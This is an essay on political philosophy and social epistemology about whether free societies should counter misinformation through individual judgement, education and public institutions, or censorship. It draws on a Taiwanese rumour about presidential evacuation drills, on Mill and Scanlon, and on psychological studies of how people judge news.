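# Can a free society defend itself against misinformation by individual judgement alone, or does it need public institutions?

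## What the dispute is about

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. People in free societies disagree about who should protect them from it. Some political thinkers hold that citizens must judge for themselves what is true, helped only by open discussion. Others reply that citizens can do this well only where schools, public media and law give them the means. A smaller group would steer what people read and hear for their own good. The question belongs to political philosophy, because it concerns what a state may do to its citizens, and also to social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another.

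A rumour that comes back every year in Taiwan is a useful test case. It claims that the island's largest military exercises, called Han Kuang, are a rehearsal for the president to flee abroad. The rumour is partly true. In August 2026 an armoured personnel carrier hurried President Lai Ching-te out of the presidential offices, as Chang and Lendon reported in *Taiwan’s leader boards armored vehicle to escape mock ‘decapitation strike’*. The government released video of the ride. But the vehicle took him to a fortified command centre near the defence ministry. The drill dates from the Cold War, and earlier presidents also took part.

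The rumour's origins are unclear. For *Chinese state media stoked allegation Taiwan’s president would flee war* (2024), Reuters asked a Taiwanese research group, the Information Environment Research Center, to trace it. The group counted 439 stories of this kind between April 2021 and January 2024, more than 93% of them from state media in Beijing and Fujian, or from Hong Kong outlets that Taiwanese intelligence officials link to the Chinese Communist Party. It dated the start to June 2021, when a Fujian newspaper called a visiting American transport aircraft a "runaway plane". But a very similar rumour was already circulating. In Cofacts' *這是什麼政府?竟然演練政府領導人撤離臺灣(!!)* (roughly, "What kind of government is this? It actually rehearses evacuating its leaders from Taiwan!!"), a volunteer on the crowd-sourced fact-checking service corrects an earlier version, citing a news story from February 2017.

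The dispute is about who should deal with such a story. Each reader could try, but a president climbing into an armoured vehicle looks much the same whether the driver is heading for a bunker or an airfield, so even a careful reader has to rely on someone else to know the destination. Other citizens can provide that information, as the Cofacts volunteer did. A school could teach why governments move their leaders in an emergency. Experts explained in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Disinformation about high officials’ “runaway” plan aims to drive wedge in Taiwan* (2022) that relocation keeps the government running and the armed forces under command. A public broadcaster can report the drill accurately, as Ma and Hiciano did in *China Steps Up Information Warfare During Han Kuang Drills* for the publicly funded channel TaiwanPlus. Facebook, where the rumour keeps resurfacing, could remove it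 or show it to fewer people.

The remaining option is the courts. Under Article 63 of Taiwan's Social Order Maintenance Act, a person who spreads rumours that undermine public order faces up to three days' detention or a fine of up to NT$30,000 (about US$1,000). The Taipei Times (2025) explained the rule after a cropped picture made it look as if a mayor were promising every resident a cash bonus. Judges do not always side with the government. Taiwan News reported that a Taipei court dismissed a case against a man accused of spreading a false claim about the cost of the vice president's speech in Brussels. The foreign ministry called the ruling "unacceptable".

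### False facts and mistaken opinions

Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, as the philosopher Étienne Brown uses the words in *Regulating the Spread of Online Misinformation*. Usage varies, however. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, reserves "misinformation" for information that is intended to mislead, and allows that it may even be true. On Brown's broader usage, a false story about where the president is going is disinformation when an editor who knows the truth prints it, but only misinformation when a worried aunt believes it and forwards it to the family.

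Separating a false statement of fact from a mistaken opinion is harder. Hannah Arendt's essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) gives a clear example of a fact. Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, and no interpretation can make Belgium the invader. An opinion, for Arendt, is how the world looks to the person who holds it. Someone with a wrong opinion still reports that view honestly, while a liar misstates it. If this distinction holds, a state could act against liars and leave alone people who are merely wrong.

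It gives uneven results when applied to the Taiwanese rumour. "The drill took the president out of the country" is plainly false. "Our leaders would run if China attacked" is a prediction and a judgement of character, and Reuters could not determine whether any escape plan exists, because the government has not published its wartime arrangements for the leadership. Other remarks fall in between. Shortly after Kabul fell in August 2021, the media personality Jaw Shaw-kong, later a vice-presidential candidate for the opposition Kuomintang, wondered on Facebook whether then president Tsai Ing-wen would resign and flee by plane. His remark was partly a jibe and partly a question, but it also nudged readers towards a factual belief.

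Fact-checkers cope by narrowing what they judge. In August 2021 the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2021) examined a long text circulating under the name of the commentator Chiu Chang. Chiu had written in 2018 that Han Kuang was a drill in how to flee to the United States, but somebody had combined that post with another article and put Chiu's name on the whole text. The Center rated the attribution "partly false" and excluded military secrets and personal opinions from its check. This limit is sensible, but it meant that the Center did not examine the most damaging part of the message, the suggestion that the leaders are cowards.

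The dispute over the line between fact and opinion is partly about who gets to draw it. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (foreign information manipulation and interference) (Yu, 2024) describes the test that a Taiwanese government taskforce adopted in 2018: malicious intent, false content and harmful results. Officials have to infer malice, and a governing party has an obvious motive to find it in its critics. The Kuomintang told Reuters that it should not be labelled a collaborator in "cognitive warfare" for criticising the ruling party. Yu, who works on exposing Chinese campaigns, urges officials to keep unsubstantiated accusations of that kind out of party politics and wants a clearer legal definition of "rumor".

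### Three positions

On the self-reliance view, citizens' own judgement, together with free discussion, is the only legitimate defence against misinformation, or at least the best one. Two prominent defenders of this view, Jacob Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff, argue in their 2026 book for counter-speech, answering false speech with further speech instead of removing or punishing it. They consider such methods more effective and less dangerous than restrictions, according to *New book calls for a global recommitment to free speech* (2026), an announcement from The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that Mchangama directs. Conklin, in *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, quotes them granting that hateful rhetoric and unverified claims "can carry real harms", but they worry about the restrictions meant to prevent those harms. Mchangama told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,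 a digital rights group, that waves of "elite panic" lead to top-down controls on online speech.

Anyone who thinks self-reliance is the best defence against misinformation has to consider experimental results on how well it works. But someone who thinks it is the only legitimate defence can support it even if it works badly, as one might support jury trial.

On the capacity view, citizens can judge well only if education and public institutions give them the means. The political philosopher Lisa Herzog defends a version in *Citizen Knowledge* (2023), arguing that a democracy depends on an infrastructure for knowledge that markets will not maintain by themselves. An example from Brown supports the view. Someone persuades parents that a vaccine would endanger their child's health. They want to protect the child, so they refuse the vaccine, which defeats their own purpose. Their reasoning may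 be sound, but they relied on others for information, as everyone does, and the information was false. If that is right, leaving people alone with whatever information reaches them does not automatically leave them free to govern their own lives.

Epistemic paternalism goes further and interferes with people's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs or understanding. Alvin Goldman argued in 1991 that it is sometimes justified. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended it in a 2013 book, doubting that people can overcome their own biases by trying harder.

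These three positions differ on more than one question. Defenders of self-reliance and of capacity agree that citizens should do the judging, but disagree about what judging requires. Someone who wants better schools and public media may detest censorship as much as Mchangama does, and a paternalist may not want the state involved at all.

### Who acts, and what the act does to judgement

Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, which Aird quotes, has three conditions, and a practice must meet all of them to count as epistemically paternalistic:

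- **Interference:** the practice interferes with people's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- **Non-consultation:** nobody consults those people on whether they should be interfered with in that way.
- **Improvement:** the interference aims, perhaps among other things, to make them epistemically better off, for instance by sparing them false beliefs.

Goldman's standard example is a judge who withholds certain evidence from a jury so that the jurors will reach the correct verdict. The jurors cannot examine the evidence and had no say in its exclusion.

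Small details can determine whether a practice is paternalistic. Suppose a news app hides stories from unreliable sites. If a reader switched the filter on, the company consulted that reader, and the practice is not paternalistic. If the company installed the filter without telling readers, to protect them from error, the practice is paternalistic. If it did so only to please advertisers, the practice is not paternalistic because it does not meet the improvement condition, though readers may have other grounds for complaint. That condition concerns only the purpose of a practice, so a ban that changes no one's beliefs can still be paternalistic.

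The definition also does not mention the state. Arguments about misinformation often conflate who acts with whether the action respects or overrides people's judgement. Brown, for example, sorts remedies by actor, into self-regulation by individuals, changes by platforms and action by governments. This is a reasonable way to organise policy, but it does not show whether each remedy respects the judgement of the people it is meant to help.

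A national statistics office, for example, is a tax-funded public body that produces figures few citizens could collect for themselves. When it publishes the unemployment rate along with its methods, it does not prevent anyone from inquiring further. A sceptic can ignore the figure or use the published methods to challenge it. The office would be paternalistic if it suppressed an accurate figure for fear that the public would misread it.

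Schools are a less clear case, since the law compels children to attend and nobody asks them about the syllabus. Still, a lesson in how to trace a photograph to its source gives pupils a new way to inquire and lets them judge the next photograph themselves. It would be different if a school kept a book from older pupils to stop them believing it, because the school would then be cutting them off from some of the evidence instead of adding to their means of inquiry.

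Private companies can override people's judgement on a scale that few public bodies match. Aird describes a man whose popular Facebook page promotes falsehoods, including the theory that 5G phone masts spread Covid-19. Facebook bans him and deletes his posts. People who wanted to look into the theory can no longer read that material, Facebook did not consult them, and its purpose was to keep them from false beliefs. The ban therefore meets all three conditions for epistemic paternalism, although no public official was involved. Individuals can be epistemic paternalists too, as when a son blocks a television channel without telling his mother, to keep her from believing its false claims. The definition does not settle whether he is wrong to do so.

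### From Milton to the "truth police"

The classic source of the self-reliance view is John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), a protest against Parliament's rule that printers needed a licence for each book. Milton trusted truth to beat falsehood in an open fight, although he would not have extended the same tolerance to Catholic writing. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gave the position its best-known defence, arguing in part that even false opinions are useful because they test true ones. The American journalist Walter Lippmann lost that confidence after the First World War. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that citizens act on pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and that under the impact of propaganda nobody could still believe in "the original dogma of democracy" (quoted in Brown). Lippmann wanted bureaus of experts to inform those who govern. This remedy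 is institutional but hardly paternalist, because the bureaus would advise rather than censor. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his conclusion. Experts may know best how to mend a shoe, he wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), but the wearer knows where it pinches. He thought the public needed better conditions for debate and persuasion, including a press that put the findings of social inquiry before ordinary readers. Present-day defenders of the capacity view largely follow Dewey. Also in 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court gave the self-reliance view its motto when he wrote that the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence".

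Brandeis's motto has been popular lately. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States in the name of free expression. In August 2026 the Washington Post published an editorial that several local papers reprinted, among them The Vindicator, as *U.S. democracy doesn’t require the truth police* (2026). The Post argued that fighting misinformation requires a final arbiter of truth, and that the struggle over who that should be politicises everything. It also defended Americans as people who can make up their own minds, which is slightly at odds with its description of voters as stubborn and guided by loyalty. The Post cited an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, in which "stripping" unreliable sources from people's feeds had almost no effect on their beliefs. The experiment in fact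 cut exposure by about 70%, according to *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), and found no measurable effect on attitudes. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher cautioned that the details are less reassuring than the headline. Critics of the Post's position also object to its vocabulary. In *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”*, Molloy (2026) complains that the people whom fact-checkers corrected have "found the word that worked", namely "censorship". The historian Fara Dabhoiwala, whom Fox interviewed in *'The most powerful publishers the world has ever seen'* (2026), criticises free speech absolutism itself. He argues that it began with an eighteenth-century hack who later sold out to the government, and that it now protects large technology companies instead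 of the public.

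## The argument that democracy must treat citizens as capable judges

The Washington Post's editorial combined the idea that nobody should be the final arbiter of truth with the idea that Americans can make up their own minds. Philosophers have developed such ideas into separate arguments. T. M. Scanlon started from what free people could allow a state to do to them. A second argument, heard more often in politics than in philosophy, is that elections seem pointless unless voters can judge. Mill's argument concerns what makes any belief worth relying on, so it would hold even if voters judged rather badly.

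### Scanlon's Millian Principle

In 1972 the American philosopher Scanlon asked why the law should tolerate speech that leads to harms it would normally try to prevent. His answer, which he called the Millian Principle, names two harms that a state may never cite to justify restricting expression. The first is the harm of coming to believe something false. The second is the harm people cause when they act because speech convinced them the act was worth doing.

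Suppose the Taiwanese rumour convinces a reservist that the president has fled. His false belief is the first harm. If he ignores his call-up because of it, the country suffers the second. Under Scanlon's principle, the government may punish the reservist for staying at home, but it may not use either harm to justify fining the person who posted the rumour.

The principle limits the state's reasons for restricting speech and does not protect any particular kind of speech. A city may stop a van from broadcasting the rumour at three in the morning because the noise wakes people, but not because they might believe it. Scanlon also distinguished giving people reasons from giving them means. He thought a state could suppress a recipe for home-made nerve gas. On the same ground, Taiwan could suppress a leaked timetable of the president's movements, since an attacker would use the timetable rather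 than be persuaded by it. The distinction is not always clear. The teaching notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, give the example of someone who tells a robber which bank has lax security. That information is both a reason to choose the bank and a means of robbing it.

Scanlon's argument for the principle goes roughly like this:

1. A state may legitimately claim only those powers that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
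2. An autonomous person must be sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action.
3. People who let the state suppress speech in order to prevent false beliefs, or to stop others from persuading them, would give up that sovereignty.
4. So no legitimate state may restrict speech for those reasons.

Autonomous people can be "sovereign" in this sense and still make mistakes, lack information and obey laws they dislike, but they cannot let the government decide for them what they have reason to believe. A state can make a citizen pay a tax that she thinks is unjust. If it could also keep from her the arguments that the tax is unjust, it would be deciding which objections to its own commands she could hear, and she could no longer judge for herself whether to obey.

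The third premise is the doubtful one. As the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out, people always decide on incomplete information, and this does not seem to stop them from acting autonomously. It is hard to see why a narrow power to remove, say, fraudulent share offers would stop them. Scanlon could answer that he was concerned with how the power is justified, whatever its effects, but that makes his principle look stricter than the concern for judgement behind it requires. He also left some room for protection that people consent to. A reader who switches on a filter and can inspect what it removes stays in charge of her own beliefs. Such consent is hard to extend to a whole population, because a majority that votes for a misinformation law also binds the people who voted against it.

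Within a decade Scanlon had abandoned most of the theory. Godfrey-Smith recounts in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* that advertising was the case that troubled him. The obvious reason to ban a deceptive advertisement is that buyers will believe it, but the Millian Principle rules out that reason. Scanlon also came to ask why a society should "bear unlimited costs" for the sake of expression, as long as they arise through what people believe.

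Scanlon's later verdict, in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), is harsher still. One part of it is headed "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He complained that the word covers too many things, since it can mean being well placed to decide, a liberty that others should not interfere with, or responsibility for one's own beliefs. In 1972 he had used it in the last sense, arguing that because listeners were responsible for their own beliefs, nobody could cite those beliefs as a ground for silencing a speaker. By 2011 he thought this "implausibly broad".

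Scanlon still accepts the Millian Principle for debate about how citizens should govern themselves, but his argument now starts from people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. A government with the power to suppress political falsehoods would clearly threaten that interest, so governments should not have that power. A law against false advertising is acceptable if it leaves such interests unharmed or serves them. In 1978 he had already argued that advertising is different because there are fairly clear criteria for the truth of a claim about a product, and because governments are less partisan between rival firms than between rival parties or religions.

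Under the 1972 theory, the state could not appeal to the damage false stories do, so it did not matter how great the damage was or how fair a regulator would be. The revision makes evidence on both relevant, and the answer can vary with the subject. A false election date resembles a false advertisement because anyone can look up the right date, while a claim like "Our leaders are cowards" can't be checked that way. False claims about a vaccine are harder to classify. A chemist can establish what is in the vial, but where parties have taken sides over vaccination, the officials in charge may no longer be neutral.

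Godfrey-Smith, who thinks Scanlon gave up too much, keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status but drops the Kantian theory of agency that supported it. He applies the revised idea to institutional rules and social norms as well as to law, and treats commerce as a special context with stricter duties of honesty. He opposes government measures against misinformation because everyone, including the authorities, is "groping forward" and will get many things wrong. But he admits that without the Kantian theory he has no decisive answer to someone who wants to weigh autonomy against other goods. He resists such weighing partly because he does not much trust the people who would do it. This distrust is distinct from respect for citizens, and it brings him closer to Mill.

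### What an election presupposes

The argument from elections reaches a similar conclusion with less philosophical machinery:

1. An election gives a government authority only if voters can judge claims about policy well enough to choose between the candidates.
2. A state that keeps claims from citizens, on the ground that they would believe the wrong ones, denies that they can judge.
3. Such a state therefore denies something on which its own authority rests.
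4. Nor can it appeal to the better judgement of its officials, because the same voters chose them, or chose the politicians who appointed them.

Rice (2026) makes a libertarian version of this argument in *The Misinformation Challenge*, published in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*. Rice argues that democratic legitimacy depends on the ability of "everyday citizens to evaluate competing claims". In Rice's view, officials are poorly placed to do this for them because they exercise power along party lines, and because rules first aimed at clearly harmful falsehoods tend to spread to speech that is merely unwelcome. Rice accepts that medical and financial misinformation hurts people, but argues that a power to decide what is true would be more dangerous to a democracy than the falsehoods.

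Other writers argue from respect, saying that a state treats adults like children when it bans a book to keep its message from the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* calls this line of thought fundamental to the free speech tradition. The objection could still hold if most adults turned out to judge badly, because a competent adult may resent being managed even when the manager is right. The argument from elections would fail in that case, because its first premise is about voters' abilities.

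Many people doubt that premise. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whom *Democratic Group Cognition* quotes, see "an addiction to romantic theories" of human nature in the history of democratic thought, and the philosopher Jason Brennan would give up democracy on such grounds. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why even clever voters may know little. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing from spending hours studying a tax bill. *Democracy and Intellectual Responsibility* (2026) goes further and argues that democracy seems to encourage intellectual negligence and carelessness.

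A defender of democracy could answer that elections get their authority from the fairness of giving everyone an equal say, so voters don't have to be good judges. This avoids doubts about citizens' judgement but removes the argument's first premise. It is also hard to believe that competence doesn't matter, because few people would want to settle tax policy by tossing a coin, even though that would be perfectly fair to all sides.

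The better reply is that the argument treats "can judge" as a single ability. Consider a town whose residents cannot test their own drinking water. They can still decide to pay for a laboratory, ask whether the water company owns it, compare the laboratory's past warnings with what later happened, and vote out a council that ignores its results. Their inability to detect lead in a glass of water is no reason to doubt their right to vote. Voters may likewise choose good institutions without being able to check every claim those institutions handle. Someone who supports a medicines regulator because she cannot run a clinical trial has judged her own limits correctly, and the state does not insult her by setting up the regulator at her request. The second premise is therefore false as it stands, because a state can hold that citizens lack the means to check a particular claim without holding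 that they cannot judge.

The jury poses the same problem for the argument. Jurors are ordinary voters, yet judges keep some evidence from them, a practice Goldman gives as an example of epistemic paternalism. Hardly anyone concludes that verdicts therefore lack authority. But a trial, unlike public life as a whole, is a special context, and Godfrey-Smith notes that people can usually say outside such contexts what they may not say inside them. A newspaper may discuss an excluded confession after the verdict. A law that hid the confession from the public would prevent citizens from asking whether the judge was right to exclude it.

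The reply about institutions has a similar limit. To choose an institution well, people need to know how it has performed, and an institution with power over information could hide its failures. The townspeople can supervise a laboratory that publishes its readings, but not one that can delete complaints about the water. The argument from elections therefore has force against officials who filter criticism of themselves or of the politicians who appointed them, but much less against a body that adds information and lets anyone dispute it.

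Rice's recommendations fit this distinction better than one would expect from the libertarian label. Rice wants public money for media literacy, fact-checking organisations, investigative journalism and research on misinformation, with safeguards for editorial independence. Rice also wants governments to make platforms disclose their algorithms and enforcement figures. A defender of the capacity view could propose much of this. But the call to fund fact-checking is in tension with other parts of the article, where Rice calls institutional fact-checking "undoubtedly politicized" and blames it for making online information less reliable. If that is right, it is unclear why the state should fund more of it.

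### Mill on beliefs that nobody may attack

Mill, in *On Liberty*, supposed that his readers no longer needed an argument against letting a legislature prescribe opinions to an unwilling people. He went on to deny that power even to a government entirely at one with its public. The competence of voters therefore does not settle the matter for him. His central argument concerns the effect of suppression on the belief that the censor wants to protect:

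1. Every person and every authority may be wrong, even when they feel certain.
2. Fallible people can have confidence in a belief only because it has survived attempts to refute it.
3. If the authorities prevent such attempts, the survival of the belief is no longer a sign that it is true.
4. So whoever silences the critics of a belief takes away the public's grounds for confidence in it, even if the belief is true.

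The Victorian Web observes that Mill has moved from the benefits of holding true beliefs to what makes it rational to hold them. Suppose, for example, that the probability of no alarming reports appearing about a product is 0.9 if it is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe, and that a buyer initially thinks the two equally likely. Now suppose that a manufacturer or a ministry silences critics whether or not they are right.

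| Cases with alarming reports that someone silences | Chance of silence if safe | Chance of silence if unsafe | Chance that a product is safe, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 / 1.00 = 90% |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 / 1.50 = 63% |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 2.00 = 50% |

In the middle row, half of all alarms vanish, whether the product is safe or unsafe. This raises the chance of silence from 0.90 to 0.95 for a safe product and from 0.10 to 0.55 for an unsafe one. Silence used to be nine times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one, and is now less than twice as likely, though the products have not changed. A buyer who knows about the silencing should be less confident that a product with no alarm is safe. A buyer who does not know will still put the chance that it is safe at 90%, when it is now 63%.

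In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi argues that social incentives against sharing evidence weaken the support for a belief much as legal silencing does, because they make it likely that the evidence people see is a lopsided selection of what exists. He offers this as a reconstruction of a main strand in Mill, and suggests that people should keep rather open minds, especially on moral and political questions, where such pressures are strong.

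Censors who try to silence only false alarms can still leave buyers no better off if they sometimes silence true ones by mistake. If they made no mistakes, silence would become slightly better evidence of safety (91%), and any alarm that got through would be proof of danger. But suppose officials silence nine in ten false alarms and, by mistake, one in ten true ones. Silence now occurs with probability 0.99 for safe products and 0.19 for unsafe ones, so a product that raises no alarm is only 84% likely to be safe. A buyer who trusts silence and heeds alarms is right 90% of the time, the same as with no censor. There are far fewer false alarms, but almost twice as many dangerous products go unnoticed. True alarms were nine times as common as false ones to begin with, so losing one in ten of them cancels the benefit of removing nine in ten false ones.

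Those starting figures favour open discussion, however. If cranks and rival firms instead raised alarms about eight in ten safe products, and nine in ten unsafe ones still attracted alarms, a product that attracted one would be only 53% likely to be dangerous. A buyer who heeded alarms would be right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The same imperfect officials would raise that to 86.5%. A flood of worthless objections ruins the evidence much as censorship does, and Mill's argument does not show that free discussion will avoid one. Blasi's *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (2024) suggests that digital technology may have unsettled some of Mill's empirical assumptions by changing how people produce, distribute and receive discussion.

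Even in the noisy case, the gain comes from sorting the alarms, which does not require removing any. If the officials marked the alarms they thought false and left them in view, buyers would have the officials' opinion and could still look at the rejected alarms. They need to see these because somebody has to find out that the officials wrongly reject one true alarm in ten. If the rejected alarms were hidden, buyers would have to take that figure from the officials, and it would itself be a belief that nobody else could refute.

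### Distrust of citizens and of censors

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that discussion is the best available way to find the truth, better than letting an arbiter declare it, but he probably did not think that open argument must end in truth. He hoped discussion would sway calmer bystanders, but did not expect it to convert the "impassioned partisan".

*Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* builds on this gloomier side of Mill's thought. It argues that if Mill was right about human nature, there is good reason to tolerate much speech that is false, demeaning or even hateful, and to deal with its considerable harms by means other than restriction. Distrust of people in general includes distrust of those who would restrict speech. Mill remarks that absolute princes usually feel completely confident in their opinions on nearly every subject. Ordinary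 people have the advantage that others sometimes contradict them. But the less they trust their own judgement, the more they rely on "the world", by which each means his own party, sect, church or class. A censor who feels unsure might do the same, and mistake the agreement of colleagues for proof.

Mill's readers disagree about how absolute a protection of speech his argument supports. Jacobson, in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties*, defends the strictest interpretation, on which no opinion may be censored for being false, immoral or even harmful. He argues that research on cognitive bias supports it. He rejects the "pragmatic" reading, on which Mill sees free speech as a wise policy, like free trade, and so open to exceptions if the facts change. He also rejects the "qualified" reading, on which Mill protects only harmless opinions. All sides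 have to explain why Mill would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but let the law punish a man who says so to an excited mob outside a dealer's house. The usual explanation is that newspaper readers have time to hear an answer before anyone gets hurt.

The pessimistic argument is stronger than the optimistic one because it does not assume that citizens are wise. But it does require some reason to fear officials more than everyone else who has power over information. Pessimists about human nature should presumably also worry about platform owners, advertisers and the propaganda offices in Fujian, none of whom Taiwanese voters can remove. A constitution can at least make officials check one another, through courts, fixed terms and a duty to publish reasons. Distrust is therefore a reason to divide the power to influence what people believe, and it is not obvious that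 leaving that power to private actors divides it better than a well-designed public body would.

### When careful citizens withdraw

All these arguments assume that responsible judgement and active citizenship go together. The philosopher Miguel Egler doubts this in *The Suspension Problem for Epistemic Democracy* (2023). His worry applies to anyone who values democracy because it tends to reach correct decisions. If it does, the result of a vote is evidence about which decision is correct, and people on the losing side ought to take it into account.

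Suppose a citizen is 70% confident that a new tax is a mistake, but a majority approves it, and majorities get such questions right 70% of the time. If the vote is independent of her own evidence, the two considerations cancel and her confidence should fall to 50%, which leaves her no opinion on which to campaign for repeal. If majorities were more reliable than that, she should think the tax was probably right. So the more capable voters are as judges, the more reason an outvoted minority has to give up its beliefs, and a democracy in which minorities stop believing in their own cause has lost part of self-government. Assuming that majorities are no better than chance avoids the problem, but it contradicts the first premise of the argument from elections.

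Egler lists related findings in *Striking a Balance*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Alex Worsnip has argued that people who respond responsibly to evidence may unfairly hand political power to opponents who do not. According to Michael Hannon, citizens who know more are more often biased and dogmatic about politics, and he and Ian Kidd have argued that intellectual humility can lead to apathy. *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* raises a similar problem about inquiry ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry). If one party's members keep looking for evidence against their own side and the other party's members never do, the inquirers will probably end up less certain and perhaps less active. The paper finds no fully satisfactory way to make this fair.

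Egler's proposed solution, which he presents as work in progress, is to treat democratic decisions as joint inquiry into what to do about a common problem. Scientists also pursue the truth together, and they constantly balance it against other things. They may not torture people to get data, and the urgency of climate change may affect how much evidence is enough to accept a theory. Citizens would likewise weigh accuracy against moral and practical demands, so a good citizen could sometimes speak up even where the evidence alone would favour silence. This seems promising, because a research group also needs someone to keep working on the less popular hypothesis. But it changes what "capable judge" means, since a citizen can be a good one while arguing for a view in which she has only moderate confidence, as long as other people argue back. Her competence lies partly in the arrangement around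 her, which is close to what the capacity view holds.

### Education, information, labels and lies

Even in their strict forms, these arguments rule out less than their defenders sometimes suggest. Scanlon's 1972 principle concerned legal restrictions on expression, and a lesson on how to trace a photograph to its source does not restrict expression. Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty. The argument from elections is also compatible with schooling, since people can learn to judge. A state that bans teachers from saying certain things is a harder case, and the MIT OpenCourseWare notes list it among the open problems for Scanlon.

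Providing public information is just as compatible with treating citizens as capable judges. When a ministry publishes footage of the president arriving at the command centre, citizens can compare it with what its critics say. But Scanlon's early theory does not oblige the ministry to publish anything. He wrote that it would be "a long step" from his principle to a right that is violated whenever someone lacks the information for an informed decision. A purely negative argument for free speech therefore allows a government to run a good statistics office but does not stop it from closing the office. The interests that Scanlon set out in 2011 give more support to public provision, because they include access to information and being in a good position to decide what to think. The legal scholar Robert Post's idea of "democratic competence" includes a similar requirement.

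A label on the rumour is counter-speech if it says where the vehicle went and links to the footage. The bare word "false" is more a request for deference, though readers may refuse it. If the label also causes a platform to hide the post, the effect is closer to removal, and Mill's objection applies again. Rice complains that even prebunking, which warns people about a falsehood before they meet it, systematically favours mainstream views. That may be a fair criticism of some programmes, but critics could answer a one-sided warning with a rival one.

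The arguments have different implications for penalties on deliberate lies. The Millian Principle makes no exception for speakers who know their claims are false, since the listener's false belief is the same either way, which is why it failed on advertising. Mill's argument seems to protect liars less, because someone who invents a danger has no evidence to contribute. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that deliberate lies lack the value that makes speech worth protecting. Disinformation damages the trust that discussion needs, and Godfrey-Smith admits that he would "perhaps" have to accept government action against it if some method could reliably detect bad faith. He rejects such action in practice because insincerity is hard to detect in politics and the bodies that would look for it often have an interest in what they find.

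The product example illustrates his practical objection. Suppose that every false alarm about a safe product was a lie, and that a law deters all of them. The law also deters half of the honest reports of real danger, because people cannot be sure that a court will believe them. Silence is then certain for safe products and has a probability of 0.55 for unsafe ones, so a buyer who hears no report can be only 65% confident that the product is safe, down from 90% before the law. Buyers who trust silence and heed alarms would make fewer mistakes than before only if the law deterred fewer than one honest report in nine.

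## How well individuals tell true news from false

The argument from elections and the claim that self-reliance is the most effective defence against misinformation both depend on ordinary people judging what they read fairly well. Psychologists have tested this ability in dozens of experiments, most with much the same design. Participants see a mixture of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have found false, often laid out like Facebook posts, and rate how accurate each one is.

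Counting how many false headlines people catch is a poor measure of their judgement, because someone who calls every headline false will catch them all. Many psychologists therefore use signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity (how well a person tells true claims from false ones) separately from response bias (the tendency to accept or reject claims whether or not they are true).

### Sensitivity and response bias

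The calculation starts from two percentages. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a person accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that the person accepts. (The name comes from radar. The "alarm" is the judgement that an aircraft is there or, in this case, that a claim is true.)

The theory assumes that every headline makes a stronger or weaker impression of truth on the reader. The impressions from true headlines form a bell curve. Those from false headlines form a second curve of the same width, usually lower down, and the two overlap. The reader has a threshold and accepts any headline that makes an impression above it. H and F reveal how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

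d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. The first formula gives sensitivity (d'), the distance between the two curves. If d' is zero, the reader accepts false claims as readily as true ones. The second formula gives response bias (c), the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reader leans towards rejecting claims if c is positive and towards accepting them if it is negative.

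| Reader | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |

These three readers are equally good at telling true news from false. They differ only in how much it takes to convince them. If a course turned the even-handed reader into the suspicious one, that reader would believe half as many false headlines, and a researcher who tested only false headlines would call the course a success. But the reader's sensitivity would be unchanged, and they would now reject half of all true news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a re-analysis that found this pattern in games meant to train people against misinformation.

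### How the average participant does

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Most of the articles reported average ratings, which cannot be used to calculate d', so Pfänder and Altay used Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of true and false news divided by the spread of the ratings. It was 1.12, which is large. If the ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true headline would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. True news had the higher average rating in 298 of the 303 results.

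Averages can hide people who do badly. Pfänder and Altay had every participant's individual ratings for 22 of the articles they reviewed, covering 42,074 people. About 80% of these people rated true news as more accurate than false news, 8% rated the two as equally accurate, and 12% rated false news as more accurate. Each person rated only about twenty headlines, so chance will explain some of that 12%.

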